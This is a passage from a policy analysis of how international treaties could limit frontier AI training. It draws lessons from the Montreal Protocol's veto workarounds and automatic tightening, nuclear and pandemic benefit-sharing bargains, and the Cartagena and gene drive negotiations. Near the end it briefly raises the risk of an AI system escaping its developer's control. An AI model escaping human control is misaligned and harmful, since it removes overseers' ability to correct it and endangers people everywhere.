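Adding members also brings a smaller gain than in Gilligan's model, where a newcomer contributes by polluting less. A state with no frontier developer has no dangerous training runs to give up, but it can offer to keep foreign developers from moving there to escape the rules, and to report where its chips are. The United States and China would value these offers if they want a limit to hold, but probably not enough to accept a much stricter limit on their own companies.

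### Ways round the veto

Negotiators can also get past a reluctant party by letting it opt out. About 10% of the formal rules in the environmental database gave states a right to opt out or file an objection. Opt-outs work well when the objector is minor. An opt-out for Zambia would hardly weaken a limit on frontier training, but one for the United States would leave most of the danger uncovered.

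Side payments can also isolate a holdout. In the 1980s, Britain was the most reluctant member of the European Community in talks on pollution from large power plants, and every member had a veto. The other governments compensated the countries that had been siding with Britain until it stood alone, and it then made concessions. Paying a holdout's allies may be cheaper than paying the holdout itself. Payments could also change governments' positions on AI, although the American government's position would be expensive to change.

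The order of voting can matter even when everyone has a veto. Suppose one camp wants a strict AI limit and another wants a lax one, but both prefer either limit to none. If the chair puts the lax limit to the vote first, the strict camp can veto it, knowing that the lax camp will then accept the strict one. If the strict limit comes first, the lax camp can veto it and get the lax one. Hovi and Sprinz use this to show that a unanimity rule does not guarantee the weakest result. The strategy fails if one party is content with no limit, which describes the current American position on global rules fairly well.

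A slower method is to begin with a broad agreement that requires little and tighten it later. Chesterman notes that human rights norms grew this way because states deliberately sought wide participation before deep obligations. This method has sometimes worked, although Downs, Rocke and Barsoom recommend the opposite.

### How the Montreal Protocol grew stricter

The best-documented success is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which states agreed to limit chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Chesterman calls it arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history. It grew out of a general framework treaty, the Vienna Convention. When it took effect in 1989, its members were 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82% of the world's consumption of CFCs, the main chemicals it covered.

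The original limits were moderate. The 1987 text of UNEP's *Article 2* required members to hold their consumption of the main CFCs at its 1986 level, then cut it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and to 50% from July 1998. The cut to 50% would take effect automatically unless two thirds of the voting members, accounting for at least two thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise. This shifted the burden of assembling support from the states that wanted a stricter rule, where it normally lies, to the states that wanted to prevent one.

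Members could also tighten the limits without a new treaty. They had to seek consensus first, but if that failed, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of total consumption could decide, and the decision bound all members, including those who had lost the vote. They adopted the first of these adjustments in London on 29 June 1990, and they took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990).

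The same meeting extended the treaty to more chemicals. UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* set a limit of zero for other CFCs and carbon tetrachloride from 2000 and for methyl chloroform from 2005, with a small allowance for producers supplying developing countries. It also dealt with the states most likely to hold out:

- Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the original chemicals per person each year could comply ten years late.
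- A Multilateral Fund would help to meet the agreed extra costs of their compliance.
- Members would ban imports of the controlled chemicals from states outside the treaty, and exports to them.

The amendment also changed the voting rule. A two-thirds majority now had to include most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting, rather than represent half of all consumption. This let developing countries, acting together, veto any later adjustment.

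They could have used the double majority to stop the treaty from growing stricter, but the members adopted further adjustments in 1992, 1995 and 1997, according to UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*. The 1992 adjustments took effect the next year and bound all parties, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. In 1995, developing countries accepted the London controls for the original chemicals, with deadlines ten years later than everyone else's (*Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*). The double majority is still in UNEP's current *Article 2*.

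This is good evidence that giving poorer states real power over a limit need not loosen it. But they used that power after receiving extra time and a promise of money, and the record does not show what they would have done without either. They also gave up less than they would under a cap on AI training, because a refrigerator works about as well with a different coolant, while a more capable model has no substitute.

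A ten-year delay for developing countries, like the Montreal Protocol's, would need more care in an AI treaty. Ozone loss depends on the total amount of chemicals released, so late compliance by small users did limited damage. But a single developer might be enough to cause an AI catastrophe, and a company could move its training runs to a country where the rules didn't yet apply. An AI treaty could adapt the protocol's consumption ceiling by letting a state keep its exemption only while the computing power on its territory stayed below a fixed amount. Kenya would qualify for a long time, but the United Arab Emirates might already be over the limit.

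The ozone treaty's trade bans would be the hardest part to copy. States outside that treaty risked losing access to most of the world market. If every country except the United States joined an AI treaty, its members would account for 45% of 2025's notable models and about a quarter of the computing power in the largest known clusters. Many of them would also depend on American chips, so a trade ban might hurt them more than it hurt the United States.

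Automatic tightening is easier to transfer. Governments could agree on a lax threshold that becomes stricter on fixed dates unless most of them, including most of the frontier states, vote to stop it. The United States would have to agree only once, and a later administration that wanted to keep the threshold lax would have to find allies or leave the agreement. Getting the United States to sign would be difficult, since a government that rejects all global regulation is unlikely to overlook a clause that tightens the threshold by default.

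## Offering benefits in exchange for support of limits

Developing countries accepted the ozone treaty's later controls with ten extra years to comply and a promise of money. Governments could offer a similar bargain on AI. States that accept a limit on frontier AI, or help to enforce one, would receive access to AI models, computing power, money or training. Efforts to spread AI's gains to other countries are called benefit-sharing, and they can come on very different terms:

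- Unconditional aid goes to a country whatever its position on limits.
- Conditional aid continues only while the country keeps to an agreement.
- A guaranteed share of future gains gives the country a percentage of whatever frontier AI goes on to earn.

Unconditional aid creates goodwill at most. A guaranteed share of AI's benefits can be part of a bargain if a country has to sign a treaty to get it, but it also gives that country a stake in how far AI development goes.

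### Proposals and the money behind them

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways frontier states and companies could share the benefits of AI. They could share the resources for building it, such as chips, data and skilled people. They could give access to finished systems through apps, connections to a company's servers or open models. Or they could share the proceeds, for instance through cash transfers, equity in AI companies or a global fund.

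Any of these benefits could depend on a country taking part in safety agreements. Dennis and colleagues point out that states with small AI industries might otherwise stay out because they fear the rules would hold those industries back. In one version, the United States would lead an alliance that develops AI safely and keeps high-risk models from non-members. This idea is based on Atoms for Peace, the American programme that spread civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s.

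The offer might not be worth much, because markets may spread AI anyway. By January 2025, people in most countries could already use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Access becomes more valuable after a cut-off like the one in June 2026, so a supplier could make its offer more valuable by cutting off access first. Dennis and colleagues list coercion among the dangers of benefit-sharing.

The best-known request for money is Guterres's proposed Global Fund for AI, which has a target of $3 billion. He called this less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, according to UN India, and Malay Mail (2026) reported that he asked technology magnates to support it. No government or company appears to have announced a pledge. By comparison, an American partnership for AI capacity in developing countries pledged $100 million in 2024. The full $3 billion would be only about 50 cents for each person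 in the developing world. Guterres has presented the fund as a way to spread AI, so a government could presumably draw on it and still oppose every limit.

Barbados and the UN held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed giving countries a basic level of computing power through regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run AI. The two proposals could form a bargain, but participants do not seem to have made access to the chips conditional on supporting the initiative.

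The summit is still some of the best evidence that a developing country will put control of frontier AI on its own agenda. Part of the demand may have come from rich non-frontier states. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's minister said the summit had heeded a call from the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister for control of frontier models. Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, but he leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so his successor will have to decide whether to keep pressing for it.

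*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026), a paper funded by Norway, proposes that the UN dialogue produce a single agreement covering both safety and access, with six annexes. One annex would set up a common framework for testing frontier models, and another would provide shared computing power and a voluntary trust fund. Governments could then trade concessions on safety for concessions on access. But the dialogue currently has no mandate to negotiate and received no new money from the UN's regular budget.

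The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues ties access to safety duties much more tightly, since only members could count on buying chips. No government has adopted it, and the American and Chinese programmes that do deliver technology have no comparable safety condition.

### Nuclear technology in return for forgoing weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the obvious precedent. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognised their right to civilian nuclear technology and committed its members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge. The members, including the five recognised nuclear powers, also promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

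Some of the promised help arrived. The IAEA supports roughly 150 countries, mostly in medicine, farming and water management. In the 1990s it helped Zanzibar eradicate the tsetse fly from its main island by releasing sterilised males. But this work depends on voluntary contributions, and the target for its main fund in the early 2020s was only about €90 million a year, or about €600,000 per country. Nuclear power itself reached few developing countries, though much of that is due to the cost of reactors rather than broken promises.

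Developing countries have complained more about the restrictions. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts sales of sensitive technology. The Non-Aligned Movement has long objected that such controls undermine a right the treaty guarantees. In 2008 the group exempted India from one of its main conditions, although India had never joined the treaty. India thus got much of the reward without accepting the bargain, while the five nuclear powers still have their weapons.

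Almost every state still joined the treaty. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and nine have them today. Aid worth €600,000 a year can hardly be the main reason states joined. Most members probably wanted their neighbours to forgo weapons and had no serious plans to build any. The promise of technology may have made the treaty easier to defend at home, but it was unlikely to restrain a government that badly wanted a bomb.

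On this evidence, a modest payment could bring in states that already lean towards an AI limit, but would do little to restrain a state determined to reach the frontier. India's reactor also shows that a benefit can give a state the means to break the limit. Providing chips and training methods carries that danger, while supervised use of a finished model carries much less because the supplier can watch for misuse and stop it.

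### Pathogen samples in return for vaccines

The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, contains a more explicit exchange. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and would receive some of the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Article 12, in the text published by "The World and Japan" Database (2025), puts sharing the samples and sequences and sharing the benefits "on an equal footing".

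In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would aim to make 20% of its output available to the WHO as it came off the production line. It would donate at least 10% of its output and reserve the rest of the 20% for the WHO to buy at affordable prices. If these companies were making 100 million vaccine doses a week, the WHO would get at least 10 million free and might be able to buy another 10 million. Third World Network, a campaign group based in Malaysia, complained during the negotiations that only the donated 10% was guaranteed.

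Governments left the detailed terms to an annex that is still unfinished. Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement without it, according to WHO (2026), and at least 60 must approve the agreement before it takes effect, according to The Independent. Negotiators did not finish the annex in time for the May 2026 assembly. By mid-November they had held nine rounds of talks without agreeing, although the Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). They plan more rounds from January to March. They now aim to finish by the May 2027 assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

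Much of the dispute is about whether the benefits will be as certain as the access. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reported that nearly all the regional blocs that spoke at the start of the September round wanted standard contracts with manufacturers. Pakistan rejected relying on goodwill instead. The EU opposes such contracts, and its chief negotiator has criticised what he calls a "transactional approach". Indonesia replied that it is normal to want to know what each side has committed to.

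*Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes African governments' plan for enforcing the exchange. Under their "federated model", samples and data would stay with countries or regions, and a manufacturer would get access only after accepting a data agreement and signing a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO. The plan's weakness is that companies may be able to get genetic sequences elsewhere. Pakistan responded that finding data somewhere is not the same as having timely, lawful and traceable access to it.

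After the September round, Ramakrishnan (2026) reported in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that a few delegations thought the stakes too high to rush. But the agreement's provisions on research, local production and supply chains are also on hold until the annex is agreed. Camelli and de Mooij count pandemic preparedness among the fields that advanced once governments combined scattered efforts into one agreement with annexes, but that design has held up the whole agreement since May 2025.

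An AI treaty built this way could leave a strict threshold out of force for years while governments argued over computing power. Governments could avoid the delay by bringing the threshold into force before settling the benefits, but developing countries would then lose their best leverage over those benefits, and fewer of them might sign.

### How a payment changes the limit a country wants

Paying a country has two opposing effects on the threshold. It gives the government a reason to support a limit it might otherwise have ignored or resisted. But if the payment grows as AI advances, the country also loses more when development stops. In the calculation based on Jones's model, raising a poorer country's benefit share from half to the full amount doubled the annual risk it should accept, from 1.35% to 2.70%.

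The terms of the offer determine which effect is stronger. In the earlier invented example, a training cap halved a poorer country's 5% annual growth but added safety worth 5.5 percentage points. Suppose frontier states offer that country either subsidised use of existing, tested models, which would add 1 point of growth, or a share of frontier profits, which would double whatever it gains from AI.

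| Offer | Growth without the cap | Growth with the cap | Net value of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Existing models, cap or no cap | 6.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Existing models, only while the cap is in force | 5.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Profit share, cap or no cap | 10.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Profit share, only while the cap is in force | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 |

An unconditional share of profits almost eliminates the country's reason to support the cap. If its government thought AI was slightly less dangerous, it would oppose the cap. Unconditional access to existing models doesn't change the country's position, because it keeps that access whether or not there is a cap.

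A profit share that ends if the cap is lifted produces the most support for the cap, but it can also lead a country to oppose tightening it. Suppose a second step would halve the growth from frontier AI again and cut the annual risk from 0.5% to 0.1%, and the lower risk is worth about 1.5 points to this country. With the profit share, the country would lose 2.5 points of growth and vote against the change. If it had accepted existing models instead, it would lose only 1.25 points and support the change.

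This contrast is probably too sharp, because access to safe systems also creates some interest in further development. A hospital that comes to rely on today's subsidised model will want the next one. But that interest is weaker than a finance ministry's interest in next year's dividend.

Money from general taxation would avoid the problem, since the amount would not depend on what AI companies earn. In Jones's model it would also make the country more cautious, because richer people place a higher value on their lives. If the country's consumption doubled to a fifth of the American level, and the country still got half the growth benefits, the risk it should accept would fall from 1.35% to 1.14%. No aid programme under discussion is anywhere near large enough to double the country's consumption.

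Dennis and colleagues suggest that a credible share of the gains from AI could persuade a country that hopes to reach the frontier to cut its own AI investment, because it would profit without the expense and risk of racing. They also cite models in which sharing technology has the opposite effect, because it brings a lagging country close enough to the leader to think it can win. Chips and training methods are therefore poor incentives for restraint in countries such as the United Arab Emirates.

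### Why a developer would keep paying

After a country has signed and opened its data centres to inspectors, its benefactor can save money by stopping the payments. Dennis and colleagues warn that frontier states might renege, which could leave countries that had planned around the benefits more vulnerable than before.

Companies' promises are not much firmer. "Broadly distributed benefits" is the first principle in OpenAI's charter, but the charter specifies no amount. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) mentions a more definite idea, the Windfall Clause, under which a company would commit in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. The company would pay only if it made those profits, so a limit strict enough to stop the most lucrative models would also shrink the payments meant to reward countries for supporting the limit.

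A benefactor has more reason to keep providing benefits if the recipients can withhold something in return. In the pandemic talks, developing countries control pathogen samples that vaccine makers want early. Few non-frontier states control anything comparable in AI. Malaysia could quit helping the United States stop chip smuggling, and a country with large data centres could turn inspectors away or refuse land and electricity for new data centres. Malawi has little to withhold except its signature and its vote, which lose most of their value once the treaty is in force.

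The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, so states without nuclear weapons could threaten not to renew it. They gave up that leverage in 1995, when the members extended the treaty indefinitely. An AI limit with an expiry date would let states promised benefits refuse to renew if those benefits had not arrived, but it would also put the limit at risk at each renewal.

Timing the exchange carefully can reduce the need for trust. A supplier can't easily take back clinics, delivered chips or trained engineers, which protects the recipient but leaves the supplier with nothing to withdraw if the recipient breaks the rules. Access through a company's servers is easy to cut off, so the recipient has little protection if the supplier breaks its promise. The two sides could instead exchange benefits and commitments in small steps, with another year of access after each successful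 inspection, or have a third party hold the money. Article 12 of the Pandemic Agreement requires every part of its exchange system to start at the same time, so that neither side benefits first.

Binding contracts like those in the pandemic talks would also help. A developer could agree with an international body to reserve part of its computing power for running tested models in developing countries. Such a contract would outlast a change of chief executive and give the recipients an enforceable claim. But it would not protect them from the developer's government, which could forbid the service, as the US government did in June.

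Even a credible bargain would mostly serve the aims of the countries that paid for it. If the United States and China rewarded other countries for joining a limit the two had already chosen, the threshold would not change, but more governments would help enforce it. Norway or Finland could pay poorer countries to support a stricter limit, but their coalition would still need the consent of the governments that control frontier developers.

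Frontier states could also offer benefits to governments that agree not to press for limits. Many governments in Geneva cared more about computing power than about thresholds, and one of them might drop a demand for independent testing in return for a data centre. Such a trade could happen without any public record.

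## What developing countries did in biosafety and synthetic biology negotiations

Negotiations on genetically engineered organisms have left a fuller public record of how expected benefits change what developing countries ask for. In 1999, more than 100 developing countries, led by Ethiopia, wanted strict rules on genetically modified crops. In 2018, African governments opposed a moratorium on gene drives, a technique that would be much harder to reverse than planting a crop. Both negotiations were under the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty that almost every country except the United States has joined.

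### The Cartagena Protocol

The Convention's members decided in 1995 to negotiate a protocol on moving genetically modified organisms across borders. By August 1998 they had a draft of 40 articles, 13 of them still entirely in dispute, according to the reporting service Earth Negotiations Bulletin. They disagreed about whether to cover products made from the organisms, who should pay for any damage, and whether to include the precautionary principle, which lets governments act against a serious danger before scientists are sure of it.

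Most developing countries, including China, negotiated as the Like-Minded Group. Their reasoning resembled the argument from unequal exposure to AI. They said the poorest countries were the most vulnerable and needed liability rules, and that it was "unjust" for rich countries to leave them to bear the dangers of rich countries' experiments. The statement appears in the *Biosafety Protocol briefing* (2001) by GMWatch, a group that campaigns against genetic engineering.

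Six food exporters opposed them: the United States, Canada, Australia, Argentina, Chile and Uruguay. The six had formed the Miami Group in the summer of 1998. *The Biosafety Protocol* (2000), a law article, describes the group's formation as the most important strategic development in the talks. Half of the group was Latin American, so the dispute was not simply between rich and poor countries. The United States could take part but not vote, because it had never joined the Convention, and Canada became the group's main spokesman, according to Third World Network.

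The talks collapsed in Cartagena, Colombia, early on 24 February 1999, when the Miami Group rejected a last compromise from the European Union. Multinational Monitor (1999) reported that the group's six members had blocked a strong protocol acceptable to about 125 other countries. Third World Network's account suggests that the text was no longer so strong, since the Like-Minded Group thought the European offer conceded too much. Both accounts say the Miami Group rejected the deal, though neither is sympathetic to the exporters.

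Governments tried again in Montreal and adopted the Cartagena Protocol on 29 January 2000. Chee, in *Delayed, but better, Biosafety Protocol*, calls the collapse a blessing in disguise, because public concern about modified food grew over the following year and made a stronger text possible. Chee writes as an advocate, but this reading is plausible. The Miami Group had the same six members in Montreal as in Cartagena, so something other than its membership must have changed for it to accept a protocol.

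### What the Protocol lets a country refuse

The *2000 Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (Centre for International Law, 2000) has different procedures for seeds and for grain. Before the first shipment of seeds or anything else meant to live in the environment, the exporter has to notify the importing country and wait for its decision, which rests on a risk assessment. Under Article 10(6), "lack of scientific certainty" about possible harm to biodiversity "shall not prevent" the importing country "from taking a decision, as appropriate", to avoid or reduce the harm.

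Article 11(8) repeats those words for organisms that people will eat, feed to animals or process, but the procedure is looser. A government that approves a new crop has to announce it in a shared database, and an importing country that objects can restrict the crop under its own laws. Exporters therefore need the importing country's consent before they ship modified seed, but they can ship modified maize unless that country has already restricted it. Grain was a much bigger business than seed, so this was a substantial concession to the exporters.

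Neither article bans anything or sets a common level of acceptable risk. Each government decides for itself, so the Protocol can be very strict in Ethiopia and barely restrictive in a country that welcomes the crops. The negotiators also postponed the question of liability. Falkner (2000) called the result an inconclusive compromise between exporters and importers that still strengthened precaution in this area.

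Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile and the United States have stayed outside the Protocol. When it was adopted, IISD warned that it would matter less without the major exporters. But their absence hurt the Protocol less than the absence of the United States would hurt an AI treaty, because a member can stop a ship at its own port even if the ship comes from a non-member.

This is probably the best evidence in this field that developing countries tighten rules. Exporters on their own would be unlikely to have written a treaty that let their customers refuse products on incomplete evidence. But the developing countries had a powerful ally in the European Union, which also wanted a protocol and whose market exporters could not ignore. Nobody can say how much the 100 or so poorer countries would have won without EU support.

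### Gene drives and the 2018 moratorium

A parent passes an ordinary gene to about half its offspring. A gene drive copies itself from one chromosome to the matching one, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. In the ideal case, if a share *q* of the chromosomes in a population carries the drive, the share in the next generation is 1 − (1 − *q*)². A drive that starts at 1% reaches 2% after one generation, 15% after four and 92% after eight, while an ordinary gene with no effect on survival would stay at around 1%.

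Real drives would spread less smoothly than this arithmetic suggests, because some mosquitoes would resist the copying and populations do not mix perfectly. The technique still attracts malaria researchers because they could release fairly few mosquitoes and spread a trait through a wild population that makes females infertile or stops them from carrying the parasite. Other people want to keep it out of the wild because nobody can recall a drive once it has spread, just as nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published.

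In November 2018, the Convention's members met in Sharm El-Sheikh, Egypt, and considered a temporary ban on releases. Bolivia strongly supported it, according to IP-Watch (2018). The clearest account of the African position comes from ETC Group (2018), which campaigned for the ban. It reported that the African Group, which negotiates for the continent's governments, opposed the ban, and that some African countries were privately unhappy about this. ETC Group said biotechnology lobbyists had taken over the African Group's position. ETC Group had no reason to invent opposition that embarrassed its own campaign, so its report that the African Group opposed the ban is more reliable than its explanation of why.

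African campaigners made the same complaint in a statement on the GMWatch site, saying that corporations and private foundations had "neutralised" their delegations.

The proposed moratorium would have failed even if every African government had supported it. The Convention's members make such decisions by consensus, and according to a news report republished by the Genetic Literacy Project, a moratorium was never likely to survive the objections of countries friendly to biotechnology. The episode is still evidence of what African governments wanted.

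In a decision that ETC Group reproduced, governments called on each other to take a precautionary approach to gene drives but did not ban them. They were to consider releases, including field experiments, only if scientists had assessed the risks of each case and measures were in place to avoid or limit harm. Where appropriate, those responsible would also seek or obtain the consent of indigenous peoples and local communities that the release might affect.

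IP-Watch reported that supporters of the moratorium praised the decision even though it did not impose one. The wording helped both sides. Because it said "seek or obtain", a project could meet the requirement by asking for consent, even if it did not get it. The decision also left enforcement to national governments. A government determined to go ahead could probably comply on paper, while a hesitant one could cite the decision as a respectable reason to refuse.

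### From moratorium to capacity

Since then, the Convention's work has moved further towards helping countries use the technology. At the 2024 conference in Cali, Colombia, governments adopted voluntary guidance on assessing the risks of gene drives. Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *Outcome Statement* (2024) welcomed the guidance and the focus on capacity-building as a turning point. Third World Network was disappointed that governments had not explicitly continued the regular scanning for new developments they had set up in 2022. An expert group carried on the assessments at a reduced scale.

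The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) voted on similar questions in Abu Dhabi in October 2025. It adopted a policy on synthetic biology, the wider field of designing and altering organisms, and rejected a moratorium on genetic engineering, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Reactions as IUCN Congress votes to adopt Policy on Synthetic Biology*. An African supporter of the result, quoted in The Ghana Report's *IUCN Abu Dhabi Congress Sets New Course*, pointed out that malaria kills a child in Africa nearly every minute, and said the decision kept every option open. The IUCN's voting members include campaign groups as well as governments, so the result is only rough evidence of what African governments think.

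In August 2025, by contrast, Burkina Faso's military government ordered Target Malaria, a research project with funding from the Gates Foundation, to stop all its work in the country, shortly after the project had released genetically modified mosquitoes there. Those mosquitoes did not carry a gene drive, but the project was meant to lead to one, and local groups had campaigned against the project for years.

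Governments met in Nairobi in July and August 2026 to prepare for the next conference. They agreed on very little, judging by the draft decision in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2026), where square brackets mark disputed text. The draft offered a choice between "reminding" countries to take a precautionary approach and "urging" them to. One version would have created a new expert group whose subjects included the combination of AI with synthetic biology, while the alternative declared such a group unnecessary.

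An attached plan proposed only voluntary actions, covering training, technology transfer and knowledge sharing, mainly for developing countries. It focused on building capacity but still listed a precautionary approach among its guiding principles, without the brackets that mark disputed text. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research wanted to go further. Its *CBD SBSTTA-28* (2026) argued that countries needed the capacity to develop and benefit from the technology "rather than additional assessments".

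Third World Network reported that much of the argument would have to wait until the conference in Yerevan, Armenia. The conference ended on 31 October with nearly 50 decisions, including one on synthetic biology, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). The announcement does not give that decision's terms, so it is unclear from this source whether governments created the expert group on AI and biology. It lists more financial, scientific and technical support for developing countries among the conference's general priorities.

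### Why Africa's position changed

Five explanations are worth testing against the three clearest episodes.

| Explanation | Strict rules on crops, 1999 | Opposition to a gene drive moratorium, 2018 | Burkina Faso's halt, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |
| Trade interest | Fits | Little trade at stake | Little trade at stake |
| Scientific capacity | Fits | Does not fit | Does not fit |
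| Donor influence | Does not fit | May fit | Does not fit |
| Pressure from civil society | Fits | Does not fit | Fits |

Expected benefit best explains the change between 1999 and 2018. North American companies sold most of the early genetically modified crops, and small farmers in Ethiopia had little to gain from them. A gene drive against malaria would mainly help Africans. The disease kills roughly half a million African children a year. If a drive halved that number, each year of delay would mean about 250,000 more child deaths.

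In 2018, though, no gene drive was ready to release, and *Malaria control* (2026) described the research as still only nearing Africa. A short moratorium might therefore have caused very few deaths, unless it discouraged research funding. African governments may have feared that it would, or that a temporary ban would become permanent.

**Trade** explains why Argentina, Chile and Uruguay sided with the United States in 1999 when most developing countries did not. It also helps explain why China joined the countries that wanted strict rules on imports, even though it was already growing modified cotton at home. But it doesn't explain countries' positions in 2018, because no one was exporting gene drive mosquitoes commercially.

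Weak scientific capacity is a good reason to want a right of refusal, since a country that can't test a seed may prefer to keep it out. But the African campaigners in 2018 said that most countries on the continent still couldn't regulate even ordinary genetic engineering. If weak capacity led to precaution, those countries should have supported the moratorium. Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* argues that countries still need evidence to weigh the benefits against the risks. Governments responded to their lack of knowledge in 1999 by asking for a right to refuse, and later by asking for laboratories.

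The influence of **donors** is harder to judge. Target Malaria had foreign money and worked with African scientists, and either could have influenced African delegations. But donors choose projects partly because the countries involved want them, so the same facts are consistent with both donor influence and a shared interest. The earlier episode also suggests that dependence doesn't always determine a country's position. Many members of the Like-Minded Group relied on American aid, loans or trade, yet they opposed the United States for years, helped by the group's size of more than 100 countries.

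In 1999, campaigners and African governments mostly wanted the same thing, so it is hard to tell whether civil society pressure changed what governments did. In 2018 they wanted opposite things, and the governments ignored the campaigners. The campaigners won in Burkina Faso, but under a military government that was also hostile to many foreign-funded organisations. The same disease was killing people there in both 2018 and 2025, so a change in expected benefit can't explain the reversal.

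A sixth explanation, that governments wanted to decide for themselves, fits all three episodes. The Like-Minded Group wanted the right to refuse a crop. The African Group didn't want an international body to take away its members' right to release a mosquito. Burkina Faso then used its own authority to stop a project. Because this explanation was found after looking at the cases, its fit with them deserves some suspicion. But it also matches what Pakistan and Indonesia told the Geneva dialogue on AI, where both objected to common rules made mainly by others.

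### What carries over to AI

AI resembles gene drives more than modified crops in its expected benefits. Governments of developing countries said in New Delhi and Geneva that they hope AI will improve medicine, schools and public services. A proposal that threatened those benefits would probably meet resistance similar to that against the gene drive moratorium, from some of the same countries that once demanded precaution. Limits on spreading AI would probably meet the most resistance, because a cap on building it would leave today's systems in use, though it might still delay new drugs.

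In the 2018 compromise, governments that refused a ban agreed to case-by-case risk assessment before any release. This suggests they might accept a similar rule for AI, which would require testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons before its developer publishes the weights. A poor country following its interests should also accept this rule, because testing slows its growth very little. The rule would need firmer wording than the 2018 compromise, however, because a developer that only has to "seek" a safety assessment could publish the model whatever the assessment found.

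The comparison with AI is weakest on where the danger comes from. In the Cartagena Protocol of 2000, developing countries won the right to refuse modified seeds, and a country could protect itself by doing so. A similar right over AI would let a government keep a foreign model out of its schools or courts. It would give almost no protection against an AI catastrophe, because a government cannot refuse an engineered virus that someone in another country made with that model, or a system that escapes its developer's control in California.

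Gene drives fall in between. Mosquitoes cross borders, so Burkina Faso's halt would not protect it from a drive that a neighbour released. But Burkina Faso can talk to its neighbours' governments, and the mosquitoes that carry most of Africa's malaria would not establish themselves in Norway. The people who took the risk were largely those who stood to benefit, whereas with frontier AI, companies in two countries would take the risk on everyone's behalf.

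The potential harm from AI is also far larger than that from gene drives, which is a reason to expect stricter positions on AI. The 250,000 lives a year in the example above are about 0.017% of Africa's 1.5 billion people. Counting only lives, a limit on AI that delayed a medical advance of that size would be worthwhile if it reduced Africans' annual risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by more than 0.017 percentage points. Even someone fairly relaxed about AI might expect a larger reduction than that.

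But governments would have to believe in the risk first. African health ministers in 2018 knew how many children had died of malaria the year before, and nobody could point to any harm a gene drive had done. AI ministers in 2027 will be in much the same position, weighing a list of useful products against a probability of catastrophe.
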